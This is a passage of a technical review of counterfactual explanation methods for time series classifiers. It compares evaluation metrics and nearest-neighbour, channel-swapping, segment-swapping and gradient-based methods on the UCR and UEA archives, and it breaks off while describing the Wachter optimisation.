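# Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Time Series Classifiers: Model-Agnostic, Nearest-Neighbour, Autoencoder and Gradient Methods Compared

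## Counterfactual explanations of time series classifiers and how they are scored

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the position of a hand during a gesture. A time series classifier assigns each series to one of several classes. The most accurate classifiers are often neural networks or large ensembles, which do not give readable reasons for their outputs. A counterfactual explanation is one way to supply a reason afterwards. It is a changed version of the input series that the same classifier puts in a different class, so the difference between the two series is one change that would have been enough to alter the output.

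The usual illustration uses ECG200, a public set of electrocardiogram recordings that contains heartbeats of 96 time steps each in two classes, normal and heart attack. In *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) trained a neural network on this set and took a beat it classified as normal. They then altered one stretch of the curve until the network classified the beat as a heart attack. A cardiologist can overlay the two curves to judge whether the network reacts to a medically relevant part of the beat.

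A series with $N$ channels and $T$ time steps is an array $x \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times T}$, where $x_{c,t}$ is the value of channel $c$ at step $t$. A recording from one electrode is univariate ($N=1$), and a recording from several sensors at once is multivariate. The classifier $f$ usually computes a probability for each class and returns the most probable class. If $f(x)=A$, a counterfactual is any $x'$ with $f(x') \neq A$, or with $f(x') = B$ if the user wants a particular class $B$. These conditions are equivalent when there are only two classes, but with more classes somebody has to choose the target. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification*, Kan, Rezaei and Liu (2025) chose the class with the second-highest probability.

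Any series that the classifier puts in class $B$ satisfies that condition, so every method also requires $x'$ to stay near $x$ in some sense. The best-known version is the 2017 formulation of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (the Wachter method, or wCF), which minimises a prediction loss plus the distance to the input. There is much less agreement on what "near" should mean for a curve.

### Why series are harder than tables

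Counterfactual explanations first became popular for tabular data, where a row has a modest number of named columns. "The bank would have granted the loan had your income been higher" is an explanation because income means something on its own. For tables, Delaney and colleagues cite a recommendation to change no more than two features. That rule does not carry over to a heartbeat, because the 37th of 96 voltages has no meaning by itself. A series of 96 steps is also short. HandOutlines, another public dataset, has 2,709 steps per series, and EigenWorms has more than 100,000 values per series across six channels.

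The values in a time series also depend on each other. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, point out that a change at one step may require matching changes at others to keep the curve realistic, and that an electrocardiogram with one abrupt peak would not convince a doctor. Keeping the series realistic is harder with several channels, because readings from sensors on one physical system tend to change together. Methods built for tabular data can fail on time series. Delaney and colleagues tried DiCE, a tabular method that returns several different counterfactuals for one input, and it did not produce a varied set within reasonable time.

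### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and small enough to check by hand. The input has one channel and eight steps:

$$x = (0,0,1,1,1,0,0,0)$$

The classifier computes the sum $s$ of steps 3 to 5 and gives class B the probability $\sigma(s-6)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. It returns B when that probability exceeds 0.5, which happens when $s$ exceeds 6. For $x$, the sum is 3 and the probability of B is about 0.05, so it returns A.

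The training data contain a series $n = (0,1,3,3,3,1,0,0)$, whose values at the three steps that matter (3 to 5) sum to 9 and whose probability of B is 0.95. It is the nearest unlike neighbour (NUN) of $x$, the closest training series that the classifier puts in another class, so it is already a counterfactual and did not have to be constructed. Two constructed counterfactuals are useful for comparison. The plateau $u = (0,0,2.1,2.1,2.1,0,0,0)$ raises all three steps by the same amount, while the spike $v = (0,0,1,4.3,1,0,0,0)$ puts the whole increase into step 4.

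| Candidate | Probability of B | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Points changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ (nearest unlike neighbour) | 0.95 | 8 | 3.74 | 2 | 5 of 8 |
| $u$ (plateau) | 0.57 | 3.3 | 1.91 | 1.1 | 3 of 8 |
| $v$ (spike) | 0.57 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 of 8 |

### Four levels of access to the classifier

Methods differ in how much access to the classifier they need. With the least access, a query returns only the class label. The toy classifier labels $x$ as A, and raising step 4 from 1 to 2 doesn't change the label, so the query doesn't show whether the change helped. If the query also returns class probabilities, it shows that the same change raises the probability of B from 0.05 to 0.12, so a search can continue in that direction.

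The next level is gradients, which give the derivative of the probability with respect to every input value at once. In the example, the derivative is about 0.045 at steps 3, 4 and 5 and zero at the other five. A search without gradients could learn this only by testing the steps. The highest level is internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes, which here would be $s$. In certain convolutional networks, combining the activations of the last layers with the final weights gives a class activation map (CAM), which scores the importance of each time step.

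A black-box classifier returns only labels or probabilities, so a method is model-agnostic in the sense that matters here only if it works from those outputs. Published definitions are looser. *Motif-guided Time Series Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) requires that a model-agnostic method need no prior knowledge of gradients, but does not mention activations in its definition.

The distinction matters in practice because many good classifiers have no useful gradient. Among established classifiers, *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearest-neighbour rule, a forest of decision trees that works on distances to short typical subsequences, and HIVE-COTE 2.0, which combines four classifiers of different kinds. The output of a decision tree jumps at thresholds and is flat between them, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.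 *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* presents CELT, a method that explicitly covers non-differentiable classifiers. Schlegel and Seidl note that the missing gradient can also be approximated from the classifier's scores. A method that copies from $n$ also needs the training series, regardless of its access to the classifier.

### Validity and proximity

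Validity is the share of generated series that do change the predicted class. For $M$ inputs with target classes $y_i$,

$$\text{validity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_i) = y_i\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Not everyone uses the word this way. *M-CELS* (2024), which introduces a method for multivariate series, scores validity by the probability of the target class. By that score $n$ is much better than the plateau, 0.95 against 0.57, although both have changed the answer and count equally in the formula above.

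Proximity is the distance between input and counterfactual, in one of three standard forms:

$$L_1 = \sum_{c,t} \lvert x_{c,t}-x'_{c,t}\rvert, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{c,t} (x_{c,t}-x'_{c,t})^2}, \qquad L_\infty = \max_{c,t} \lvert x_{c,t}-x'_{c,t}\rvert$$

L1 gives the plateau and the spike the same distance. L2 gives the plateau a smaller distance, and L-infinity, which records only the largest single change, separates them most sharply. L-infinity also reveals spikes in practice. Delaney and colleagues found that wCF's counterfactuals were closer to the input than the nearest unlike neighbours were by L1 and L2, but farther by L-infinity.

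L1 and L2 distances grow with the length of the series, so raw values from different datasets cannot be compared directly. Delaney and colleagues therefore divide the distance from the original series to the counterfactual by the distance to the nearest unlike neighbour, $d(x,x')/d(x,n)$. A value below 1 means that the counterfactual is closer to the original than that training example is. The plateau has a ratio of 0.41 in L1, and the spike has a ratio of 1.65 in L-infinity.

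How a paper treats failures matters as much as which distance it uses. A method that returned every input unchanged would have perfect proximity and no validity. Refoyo and Luengo (2025), who built an evolutionary method called Multi-SpaCE, treat validity as a requirement and compute the other scores on valid counterfactuals only. This is sensible, but it can favour a method that succeeds only on easy inputs, close to the boundary between classes, because its average distance comes from those inputs alone. Kan and colleagues suspect that this explains one method's good distances on multivariate data. Distances mean little without validity scores, and the fairest comparison uses inputs on which every method succeeded.

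All three distances also ignore the order of the time steps. Schlegel and Seidl describe two counterfactuals at the same L2 distance, one that shifts a single segment and one that adds fast noise to the whole series. They recommend adding dynamic time warping (DTW), which aligns the two series by stretching them locally in time before measuring the distance, so a pattern that arrives slightly late adds little to the distance.

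### Counting the changed points

Sparsity is about how few time points a counterfactual changes. The plain version counts every point whose value differs at all and divides by the number of points:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N T}\sum_{c,t} \mathbf{1}\left[x_{c,t} \neq x'_{c,t}\right]$$

Lower is better here, as in Refoyo and Luengo, and $n$ scores 5/8, or 0.625. *M-CELS* reports the share of points left unchanged, where higher is better and $n$ would score 0.375. Higher is also better in *Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2024), where a counterfactual that alters every time point scores 0. A reported sparsity of 0.9 can therefore be very good or very bad, depending on the paper's convention.

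The more serious problem is that the plain count of changed points can be high even when a plot shows few changes. Kan and colleagues show this on GunPoint, a dataset of 150-step series that record an actor's hand position while drawing a replica gun or pointing a finger. When they ran wCF on one series, the plotted counterfactual visibly differed from the original only at steps 50 and 82, but its $L_0$ was 1.0, meaning that 100% of the points had changed. wCF had moved all 150 values, nearly all of them by less than the eye can detect, and $L_0$ counts a tiny change the same as a large one.

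Their remedy is to count a point only if it moved by at least a fixed fraction $\tau$ of the range of the original series, its maximum minus its minimum. As a share of all points:

$$\text{ThreshL0} = \frac{1}{N T}\sum_{c,t} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\lvert x_{c,t}-x'_{c,t}\rvert \geq \tau \cdot \text{range}(x)\right], \qquad \tau = 0.0025$$

In the GunPoint case the score falls from 1.0 to 0.013, or 2 points out of 150. This example uses a threshold of 0.1%, while the paper's standard value is 0.25%. The standard value comes from plotting. A default chart in matplotlib, the common Python plotting package, is 4.8 inches high, or 1,440 pixels at 300 dots per inch, and the default line is 2 pixels wide. Two lines that differ by 0.25% are therefore less than 4 pixels apart and run into each other. This rule is reasonable for a chart on a page but weaker for an engineer who zooms in. The threshold also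 depends on the range, so one large outlier in the original raises it for every other point.

A change too small to see may still be what flips the class. Kan and colleagues test for this by restoring every below-threshold change to its original value and querying the classifier again. If the class reverts, they call the counterfactual sensitive. For example, the toy classifier assigns $w = (0,0,1.002,1,3.999,0,0,0)$ to B because its sum is 6.001. The range of $x$ is 1, so the threshold is 0.0025, and the change of 0.002 at step 3 falls below it. The only visible change is at step 5. Restoring step 3 to 1 lowers the sum to 5.999, and the class reverts to A. A reader looking at a plot of $w$ would wrongly conclude that the change at step 5 was enough to flip the class. Kan and colleagues found a real instance on GunPoint, where the flip depended on an invisible change at step 35.

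### Contiguity

Two counterfactuals can change the same number of points and differ greatly in how easy they are to read, because one changes a single stretch and the other changes dots all over the curve. Contiguity captures this. Delaney and colleagues argue that a good counterfactual changes a single unbroken stretch, since the meaningful patterns in a series tend to be stretches. The usual score is the number of separate changed segments. For one channel, with $m_t = 1$ if step $t$ changed, $m_t = 0$ if not, and $m_0 = 0$,

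$$\text{NumSeg} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,(1-m_{t-1})$$

All three candidates in the table score 1, the best possible value.

Tiny changes also distort the count of changed segments. When wCF alters every point of a series, the changed points form one segment, so the most scattered method gets a perfect score. Ignoring changes below a threshold fixes this but can inflate the count for other methods. If a counterfactual replaces the whole series with its nearest unlike neighbour, the two curves will touch or cross at a few places by chance, and each of these splits the change in two. Kan and colleagues show a case with three counted segments where a viewer would see one. They allow gaps of up to 1% of the series length, which reduces the count to one.

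Contiguity is not always desirable. Kan and colleagues mention the Earthquakes dataset, which consists of isolated peaks separated by zeros. An explanation made of scattered points may be right for such data.

### Plausibility

A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real data, and the common test hands it to an outlier detector fitted to the training series. Three detectors recur. An Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags points that a few splits suffice to isolate. The Local Outlier Factor flags points in regions much sparser than those around their neighbours. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training data and flags whatever lies outside. Authors report either the share of counterfactuals that the detector flags or, as Refoyo and Luengo do, the detector's score $o$ rescaled to the range it takes on the training series:

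$$\text{outlier score} = \frac{o(x') - \min_i o(x_i)}{\max_i o(x_i) - \min_i o(x_i)}$$

The detectors disagree widely. Delaney and colleagues ran several of them on the same wCF counterfactuals for CBF, a simulated dataset. The Local Outlier Factor flagged 9%, the Isolation Forest 15% and the one-class SVM 69%. On GunPoint, the choice of detector also changed the ranking of methods. The Local Outlier Factor flagged their own method, Native Guide, more often than wCF, while the other detectors flagged it less often. A plausibility figure from a single detector is therefore weak evidence for preferring one method to another.

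Kan and colleagues drop outlier detectors and measure distance inside the classifier. They take the network's last-layer representation $r'$ of the counterfactual, compute $D(r')$, the average squared distance to the five nearest training representations, and divide by the average of the same quantity over the training series:

$$\text{Dist}_{\text{all}} = \frac{D(r')}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D(r_i)}$$

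A value near 1 means the counterfactual lies about as close to the training data as a typical training series does. This score avoids training an autoencoder, which is hard to do reliably on small datasets. However, plausibility then depends on the classifier as well as the curve, and the ranking of methods on this score shifts between classifiers.

DTW can also serve as a plausibility score, and *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) uses it alongside an Isolation Forest. On CBF, the paper's method and an earlier one, Glacier, have almost equal Isolation Forest scores (1.000 and 0.987), but Glacier's DTW distance is about seven times as large. The new method's lead on DTW is unsurprising, as the paper acknowledges, because its training loss contains a term matched to that score.

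### The UCR and UEA archives

Almost all of these scores come from two public collections. The UCR archive, from the University of California, Riverside, holds univariate datasets. It grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 128 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018, *The UCR Time Series Archive*). Each dataset has one fixed split into training and test series, so that others can reproduce a result exactly. Most of the series are z-normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an L-infinity distance of 1 means the largest change at any time point is one standard deviation. Training sets vary greatly in size. Beef has 30 training series for five classes, which leaves few candidates for a nearest unlike neighbour, while StarLightCurves has 1,000 for three.

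The University of East Anglia (UEA) archive is the multivariate counterpart. It appeared in 2018 with 30 datasets, and Middlehurst and colleagues have since expanded it to 133 classification problems and renamed it Multiverse. Counterfactual studies that report results on "the UEA archive" generally use the original 30 datasets or a selection from them.

Dataset selection is the weak point in how counterfactual methods are evaluated. Kan and colleagues observe that studies often use 5 to 10 datasets and a single classifier; Delaney and colleagues used five datasets. Dau and colleagues show how misleading a chosen subset can be. They invented a deliberately silly distance measure that ignores the first quarter of every series, and it beat ordinary Euclidean distance on all 20 datasets they chose to report. On the full set of 85 datasets then in the archive, it won on 19 and lost or drew on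 66.

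## Copying values from the nearest unlike neighbour

The easiest counterfactual to obtain is a training series that the classifier assigns to another class. It is certain to look realistic because it is a real recording, but it usually explains little. Recordings of two different heartbeats differ almost everywhere, so a reader cannot tell which differences affect the classification. In the worked example, $n$ differs from $x$ at five of the eight steps, although the classifier uses only three. The methods in this section therefore take realistic values from the neighbour but try to copy as few as possible.

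### Finding the neighbour

In their experiments, Delaney and colleagues found the neighbour by Euclidean distance, which compares values at the same time step. They remark that DTW often suits time series better, and later software has adopted it. *NUNCF*, a documentation page for the Python package TSInterpret, lists DTW and a single neighbour as the defaults. The Python package tscf-eval also defaults to DTW, and its *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.native_guide* notes that Euclidean distance is faster but ignores alignment in time. DTW can return a neighbour whose peak comes later than the one in the original series, which causes problems when the next step copies values by position.

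The second choice is which training series are eligible. *Info-CELS* (2024), whose later method also starts from this neighbour, defines it as the closest instance from a different class. "Class" could mean the dataset's label or the classifier's, but only the classifier's label guarantees that copying the whole neighbour would change the prediction.

Suppose the toy training set also contains $m = (0,0,2,2,1,0,0,0)$ with the label B. Its values at steps 3 to 5 sum to 5, so the classifier gives B a probability of 0.27 and wrongly returns A. Because $m$ is closer to $x$ than $n$ is (an L2 distance of 1.41 against 3.74), a search by true label selects $m$. Copying every value of $m$ into $x$ still gives class A, so the method ends without a counterfactual. A search by predicted class skips $m$ and selects $n$. It can also select a series labelled A that the classifier puts in B, which is a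 valid neighbour because the explanation concerns the classifier's predictions, not the true labels.

Both rules select the same neighbour if the classifier gets every training series right, so the mistake is easy to overlook. tscf-eval runs the classifier over the reference set once and filters on its predictions. TSInterpret's worked example for the method of Delaney and colleagues passes the training set with its true labels. A user who wants the guarantee below should pass the predicted labels instead.

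### Native Guide

Delaney and colleagues named their method Native Guide after their term for a training series that guides the explanation. Its main version needs an importance weight for each time step. For a convolutional network, the weights come from the class activation map, so TSInterpret restricts its implementation to such networks.

1. Retrieve the neighbour $n$ and compute the importance weight of each of its time steps.
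2. Start with a window of length $\ell = 1$.
3. Place the window where the total weight inside it is largest, and copy the neighbour's values there into the input. If the window starts at step $a$, the candidate is $x'_t = n_t$ for $a \le t < a+\ell$ and $x'_t = x_t$ elsewhere.
4. Query the classifier. If the class has changed, return $x'$. If not, increase $\ell$ by one and go back to step 3.

In the toy example each of steps 3 to 5 contributes its own value to the sum, and $n$ has the value 3 at all of them, so they tie for importance. Taking the earliest in a tie, the first window covers step 3. Copying it raises the sum from 3 to 5 and the probability of B to 0.27, so the class is still A. The second window covers steps 3 and 4 and gives

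$$x' = (0,0,3,3,1,0,0,0)$$

with a sum of 7 and a probability of 0.73, so the classifier returns B. The L1 distance is 4, half that of the bare neighbour, and 2 of 8 points have changed. The plateau from the previous section has a smaller L1 distance of 3.3, because an optimiser can stop just past the boundary. Native Guide can only take the values that the neighbour offers, and so it overshoots.

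The search always finds a counterfactual. At $\ell = T$ the window covers the whole series and $x'$ equals $n$, which the retrieval step chose from the series that the classifier puts in another class. The L1, L2 and L-infinity distances from $x$ to $x'$ never exceed those from $x$ to $n$, because at each time step $x'$ takes its value from either $x$ or $n$.

TSInterpret's example for the method of Delaney and colleagues shows one run on ElectricDevices, a dataset with 96 steps per series. The window starts as the single step at index 61 and grows one step at a time, mostly to the left, until it covers the eight steps from index 56 to index 63. The explanation is useful because it changes only one continuous piece, about a twelfth of the series.

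The guarantee covers only validity, and some runs return the whole neighbour. Experiments with DiscoX, a method described below, counted this as a failure, and by that count the activation-map version of Native Guide failed at least half the time. This does not contradict the proof, but a validity of 100% can include many cases in which the method returned a training series.

Several procedures are called Native Guide. One of them blends the input with the neighbour without importance weights, using DTW barycentre averaging, which aligns the two curves in time before taking a weighted mean. In tscf-eval the neighbour's weight rises in steps of 0.01 until the class changes, and the worst case is again the neighbour itself. The blended curve has no visible joins, but it differs from the input at nearly every step. tscf-eval makes blending its default and calls it the original method, whereas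 the 2021 experiments used the activation map. The activation-map version changes far fewer steps, so a benchmark table that lists "Native Guide" without naming the version is hard to interpret.

A third version suits classifiers without activation maps. It grows a window as before, but places it where $\lvert n_t - x_t\rvert$ is largest. This gives the same answer in the toy example, because the neighbour differs most from the input at exactly the steps that matter to the classifier. In general, though, the largest differences may fall elsewhere, and the window may have to grow long to reach the steps that matter.

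Any version of this method can produce several explanations for one input by starting again from the second-nearest unlike neighbour, then the third. Delaney and colleagues show two such counterfactuals for a single series, each built from a different neighbour.

### The original experiment

Delaney and colleagues tested the activation-map version on a fully convolutional network with three convolutional layers. After those layers, the network averages each feature over time, which makes the activation map available. They compared this version with two baselines, the unmodified nearest unlike neighbour and wCF. They ran wCF with the Nelder-Mead optimiser, which needs no gradients, and stopped once the target class reached a probability of 0.5.

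Native Guide's counterfactuals, like wCF's, were significantly closer to the input in L1 and L2 than the bare neighbour was. The bound above already rules out a greater distance, so this result shows that the windows were usually well short of the full series. Native Guide's advantage was clearer in the plots, where wCF made scattered changes with erratic spikes while Native Guide changed one stretch. On Coffee, a set of spectrographs of Arabica and Robusta beans, that stretch lay in a region that carries information about caffeine, which Arabica has less of.

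The second experiment ran outlier detectors on the counterfactuals. The table gives the share flagged as outliers, first for wCF and then for Native Guide, and lower is better. The last row gives the one-class SVM's result on the matrix profile, a transformed series that records each window's distance to its closest match.

| Dataset | CBF | Chinatown | Coffee | ECG200 | GunPoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
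| Training series | 30 | 20 | 28 | 100 | 50 |
| Steps per series | 128 | 24 | 286 | 96 | 150 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.48 / 0.37 | 0.41 / 0.37 | 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.20 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.09 / 0.00 | 0.11 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.22 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.23 |
| One-class SVM | 0.69 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.11 |
| One-class SVM, matrix profile | 0.61 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.22 | 0.43 / 0.21 | 0.44 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.30 |

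The detectors flagged a smaller share of Native Guide's counterfactuals than of wCF's in 18 of the 20 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. On ECG200, the one-class SVM flagged half of wCF's counterfactuals and 16% of Native Guide's, but the gap under the Isolation Forest was only two percentage points. Coffee has just 28 test series, so its four-point gap under the Isolation Forest amounts to about one series. Some of Native Guide's lead also comes from how the detectors are trained, because they learn what is normal from the same training series that Native Guide copies values from.

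The evidence that the method is model-agnostic is thinner than the evidence that its counterfactuals are plausible, because all of the published results come from one convolutional network. Delaney and colleagues mention finding counterfactuals for other classifiers but did not report them.

### CoMTE: swapping whole channels

CoMTE, the method introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020), copies complete channels from a training series, called the distractor. The paper uses monitoring data from supercomputers, where one run of a program on one machine produced as many as 839 time series of memory, processor and network activity. With hundreds of channels, a time window is the wrong unit of explanation, because an administrator who sees the label "memory leak" first needs to know which channels to look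 at.

Let $A$ be a diagonal $N \times N$ matrix with a 1 for each channel to swap and a 0 for each channel to keep. The candidate is

$$x' = (I - A)\,x + A\,n$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. CoMTE looks for the $A$ that minimises

$$L = \big(\max(0,\ \tau - f_B(x'))\big)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\ \lVert A\rVert_1 - \delta)$$

where $f_B(x')$ is the probability of the target class and $\lVert A\rVert_1$ is the number of swapped channels. Ates and colleagues set $\tau = 0.95$, so the search gains nothing from pushing the probability beyond 95%. They set $\delta = 3$, so the first three channels cost nothing, on the ground that people find about three items in an explanation manageable.

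CoMTE chooses distractors from the training series that belong to the target class and that the classifier also assigns to it, taking those nearest to the input by Euclidean distance. Requiring both conditions is stricter than validity requires, but it keeps misclassified series out of the explanation. CoMTE tries several distractors, as many as the user's time allows, and returns the best result.

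Ates and colleagues prove that finding the best set of channels is NP-hard, so CoMTE uses heuristics. The faster one is hill climbing with random restarts. It starts with a random set of channels, tries small random changes, keeps any that do not raise the loss, and stops after a fixed number of unsuccessful attempts. After repeating this from other random sets, it drops every channel that does not affect the target probability. If no channels remain, CoMTE uses a greedy search, which tries each remaining channel in turn, keeps the swap that raises the target probability most, and repeats until the probability reaches $\tau$.

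CoMTE takes every channel it copies from a single distractor $n$, so at least one choice of $A$ is guaranteed to give a valid counterfactual, as with Native Guide. Swapping every channel turns $x$ into $n$, which the classifier already puts in the target class. Mixing channels from several training series would remove this guarantee.

Some implementations can miss a counterfactual that exists. The published greedy search makes the best available swap in each round, even if that swap doesn't help, so it can go all the way to the full distractor. The search in tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.comte* stops as soon as no single swap raises the target probability. For example, if a classifier returns B only when temperature and pressure are both high, swapping either channel alone doesn't raise B's probability, so this version returns the input unchanged.

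The loss can also be lower for an invalid counterfactual than for a valid one. With tscf-eval's default of $\lambda = 0.8$, a counterfactual with five swapped channels has a loss of at least 1.6, while missing the target class entirely adds at most $0.95^2$, or about 0.9. When tscf-eval compares distractors by this loss, it therefore ranks a failed attempt with three swaps above a valid one with five.

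Ates and colleagues' results show why the format appeals to engineers. They trained a random forest to recognise performance problems and used CoMTE to explain why it had labelled one run a memory leak. The explanation consisted of two of the available series. One was the rate of memory page allocations, which rose and fell periodically in the leaking run. The other was the number of successful allocations of very large pages, which are not necessarily linked to leaks. Ates and colleagues concluded that their training data were probably biased towards machines with unfragmented memory, because all their test programs were short. For the same run, SHAP, which assigns an importance score to each input feature, returned 187 features with very similar scores.

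They also checked the explanations against logistic regressions known to use fewer than ten channels each. CoMTE never named a channel that the classifier did not use. Most of its explanations contained fewer than three channels, and the hardest cases needed up to ten.

CoMTE identifies the relevant channel but not the relevant time steps, as Schlegel and Seidl point out. A univariate series has only one channel to swap, so any counterfactual CoMTE returns for it is the unmodified neighbour.

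The counterfactuals can also be implausible. Ates and colleagues argue that the copied series are realistic because they come from the same system, but while each channel is realistic separately, the combination may not be. *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2022) argues that swapping channels can break the correlations between them. For example, the 24 channels of NATOPS, one of Ates and colleagues' own datasets, are the coordinates of a person's hands, thumbs, wrists and elbows during aircraft-handling signals. Replacing the height of a hand but not of its wrist can produce an anatomically impossible arm.

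### AB-CF and DiscoX: swapping fixed-length segments

Segments of fixed length sit between Native Guide's single window and CoMTE's whole channels. Li, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Based Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series*, cut the input into consecutive segments, each a tenth of the series long. Their method, AB-CF, takes each segment alone, fills the rest of the series with zeros and asks the classifier for its class probabilities $p_c$. It then ranks the segments by Shannon entropy,

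$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

which is near zero when the classifier is confident and highest when all classes look equally likely. AB-CF copies the lowest-entropy segment from the nearest neighbour in the target class, then the two lowest, and so on until the class changes. Despite the name, the procedure uses no attention layer. Schlegel and Seidl describe AB-CF as drawing on attention mechanisms inside neural classifiers, but the steps that Li and colleagues publish need only output probabilities.

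Ranking segments by entropy can put irrelevant ones first, because low entropy means only that the classifier gives a high probability to some class, which may be the class it gives to a flat line. In the toy example with segments of one step, a padded segment from steps 3 to 5 has a sum of 1 and a probability of B of 0.007, while one from any other step is all zeros and has a probability of 0.002. The five steps that don't affect the classifier's output therefore have the lowest entropy, and AB-CF copies them first. Only the sixth and seventh copies change steps that matter. The result, $(0,1,3,3,1,1,0,0)$, changes 4 of 8 points at an L1 distance of 6, compared with 2 points and a distance of 4 for Native Guide.

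Li and colleagues tested AB-CF on seven UEA datasets with 3 to 24 channels. It reached the highest target probability of the three methods they compared, took under a second per counterfactual, and left almost half of the data points unchanged. They used the blending version of Native Guide, which changes nearly every data point, so AB-CF's lead in sparsity is weak evidence that it would also be sparser than the activation-map version.

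The guarantee does not hold for AB-CF, because copying all of its segments does not always reproduce the neighbour. The ArticularyWordRecognition series, for example, have 144 steps, and a tenth of that is 14.4. Ten segments of 14 steps end at step 140, so the last four steps always keep their original values. Only two of the seven datasets have lengths divisible by ten. Li and colleagues also take the neighbour "from the target class in the training dataset". If that means the true label, even a complete copy may not change the predicted class. Failures from either cause are probably rare.

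DiscoX is designed without the guarantee. It looks for the part of the input least like anything in the target class, whereas Native Guide looks for what is typical of the neighbour. DiscoX joins all the training series of the target class into one reference series, with separators so that no window spans two of them. For each window of the input, again a tenth of the series by default, it finds the most similar window in the reference. The input window whose closest match is least similar is the discord.

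DiscoX replaces the discord with its closest match and then softens the change. If $x^{*}$ is the input with the replacement made, the candidate is

$$x' = (1-w)\,x + w\,x^{*}$$

where $w$ rises in steps of 0.01 until the class changes. If $w$ reaches 1 without a change of class, DiscoX adds the next discord and blends again. Blending lets it stop close to the boundary between classes, which Native Guide's all-or-nothing copying cannot do.

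The replacements may come from different training series and from different moments within them. After DiscoX has replaced every window, the input consists of pieces from the target class but need not match any real series, and the classifier can assign it to any class. The advantage is that DiscoX has more pieces to choose from, so it may find a suitable one elsewhere in the target class even when the nearest neighbour has none at that position. In its own experiments, which counted a returned neighbour as a failure, DiscoX failed less often than Native Guide and CoMTE.

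Some evolutionary methods also copy values from the neighbour, but they evolve the mask that selects which points to copy.

### Where copying goes wrong

Copying by position assumes that the two series are aligned in time. Suppose the input is a heartbeat with its peak at step 10, and the neighbour's peak comes at step 14. Copying the window over steps 13 to 16 adds the neighbour's peak without removing the original, so the counterfactual has two peaks. Retrieving the neighbour with DTW makes this more likely, because DTW barely penalises such shifts. The blending version of Native Guide avoids the problem by aligning the curves before averaging them. DiscoX partly avoids it by matching windows by shape wherever they occur. But it normalises the level and scale of the windows before comparing them, so a matching piece can sit higher or lower than the curve around it.

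Even a well-aligned paste leaves joins at its edges. In the toy result, the curve jumps from 0 to 3 between steps 2 and 3. The largest jump is 1 in the input and 2 in the neighbour, so neither contains a jump this steep. A network with filters that respond to sudden changes might change its answer because of the join rather than the pasted shape, which would mislead a reader of the plot. Joins might also explain why the Local Outlier Factor flagged more of Native Guide's counterfactuals than wCF's on GunPoint, where the recorded hand moves smoothly. Delaney and colleagues did not test this.

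When the training set is small, the nearest unlike neighbour tends to be farther from the input. ERing, one of the datasets that Li and colleagues used, has 30 training series for six classes, an average of five candidates per class. If none of the five resembles the input, the method has to copy a longer window, or the whole neighbour, to change the class. Schlegel and Seidl add that relying on neighbours favours patterns that occur often in the data, so the method may never produce a rare but valid alternative.

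If the classifier puts every training series in the same class, no unlike neighbour exists. In that case, tscf-eval's implementation of Native Guide uses the mean of the reference set instead and warns that the result may not be valid, while its implementation of CoMTE returns the input unchanged.

Copying also exposes training data. Ates and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an administrator can look up the logs of the run that served as the distractor. It is a problem when the training series are patients' heartbeats, because a pasted window reproduces part of one patient's recording exactly. Native Guide's guarantee of validity depends on its worst case, in which it copies the complete recording. tscf-eval offers a version that copies from the average of five unlike neighbours, so that no single record appears in the output. That version loses the guarantee, because the average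 of five series from other classes may itself fall in the input's class.

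## Changing the series by following the classifier's gradient

An optimiser that follows the classifier's gradient can set every time step freely, so it avoids Native Guide's overshoot. The basic version has no term that keeps the curve realistic, and most later versions were designed to add one.

### The Wachter method

Training a neural network means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights until a loss is small. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead:

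$$\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\big(f_B(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term is the squared gap between the probability of the target class, $f_B(x')$, and the desired value $y'$, for example 1. The second is the distance to the input. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss favours closing the gap over staying close to the input. In practice, a simple search replaces the maximisation over $\lambda$. The optimiser minimises the loss for one value of $\lambda$ and, if the output is not close enough to $y'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again.

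Each gradient step updates every time step at once:

$$x'_t \leftarrow x'_t - \eta\left[\,2\lambda\,\big(f_B(x')-y'\big)\,\frac{\partial f_B(x')}{\partial x'_t} + \frac{\partial d(x,x')}{\partial x'_t}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The 2017 paper uses Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable.

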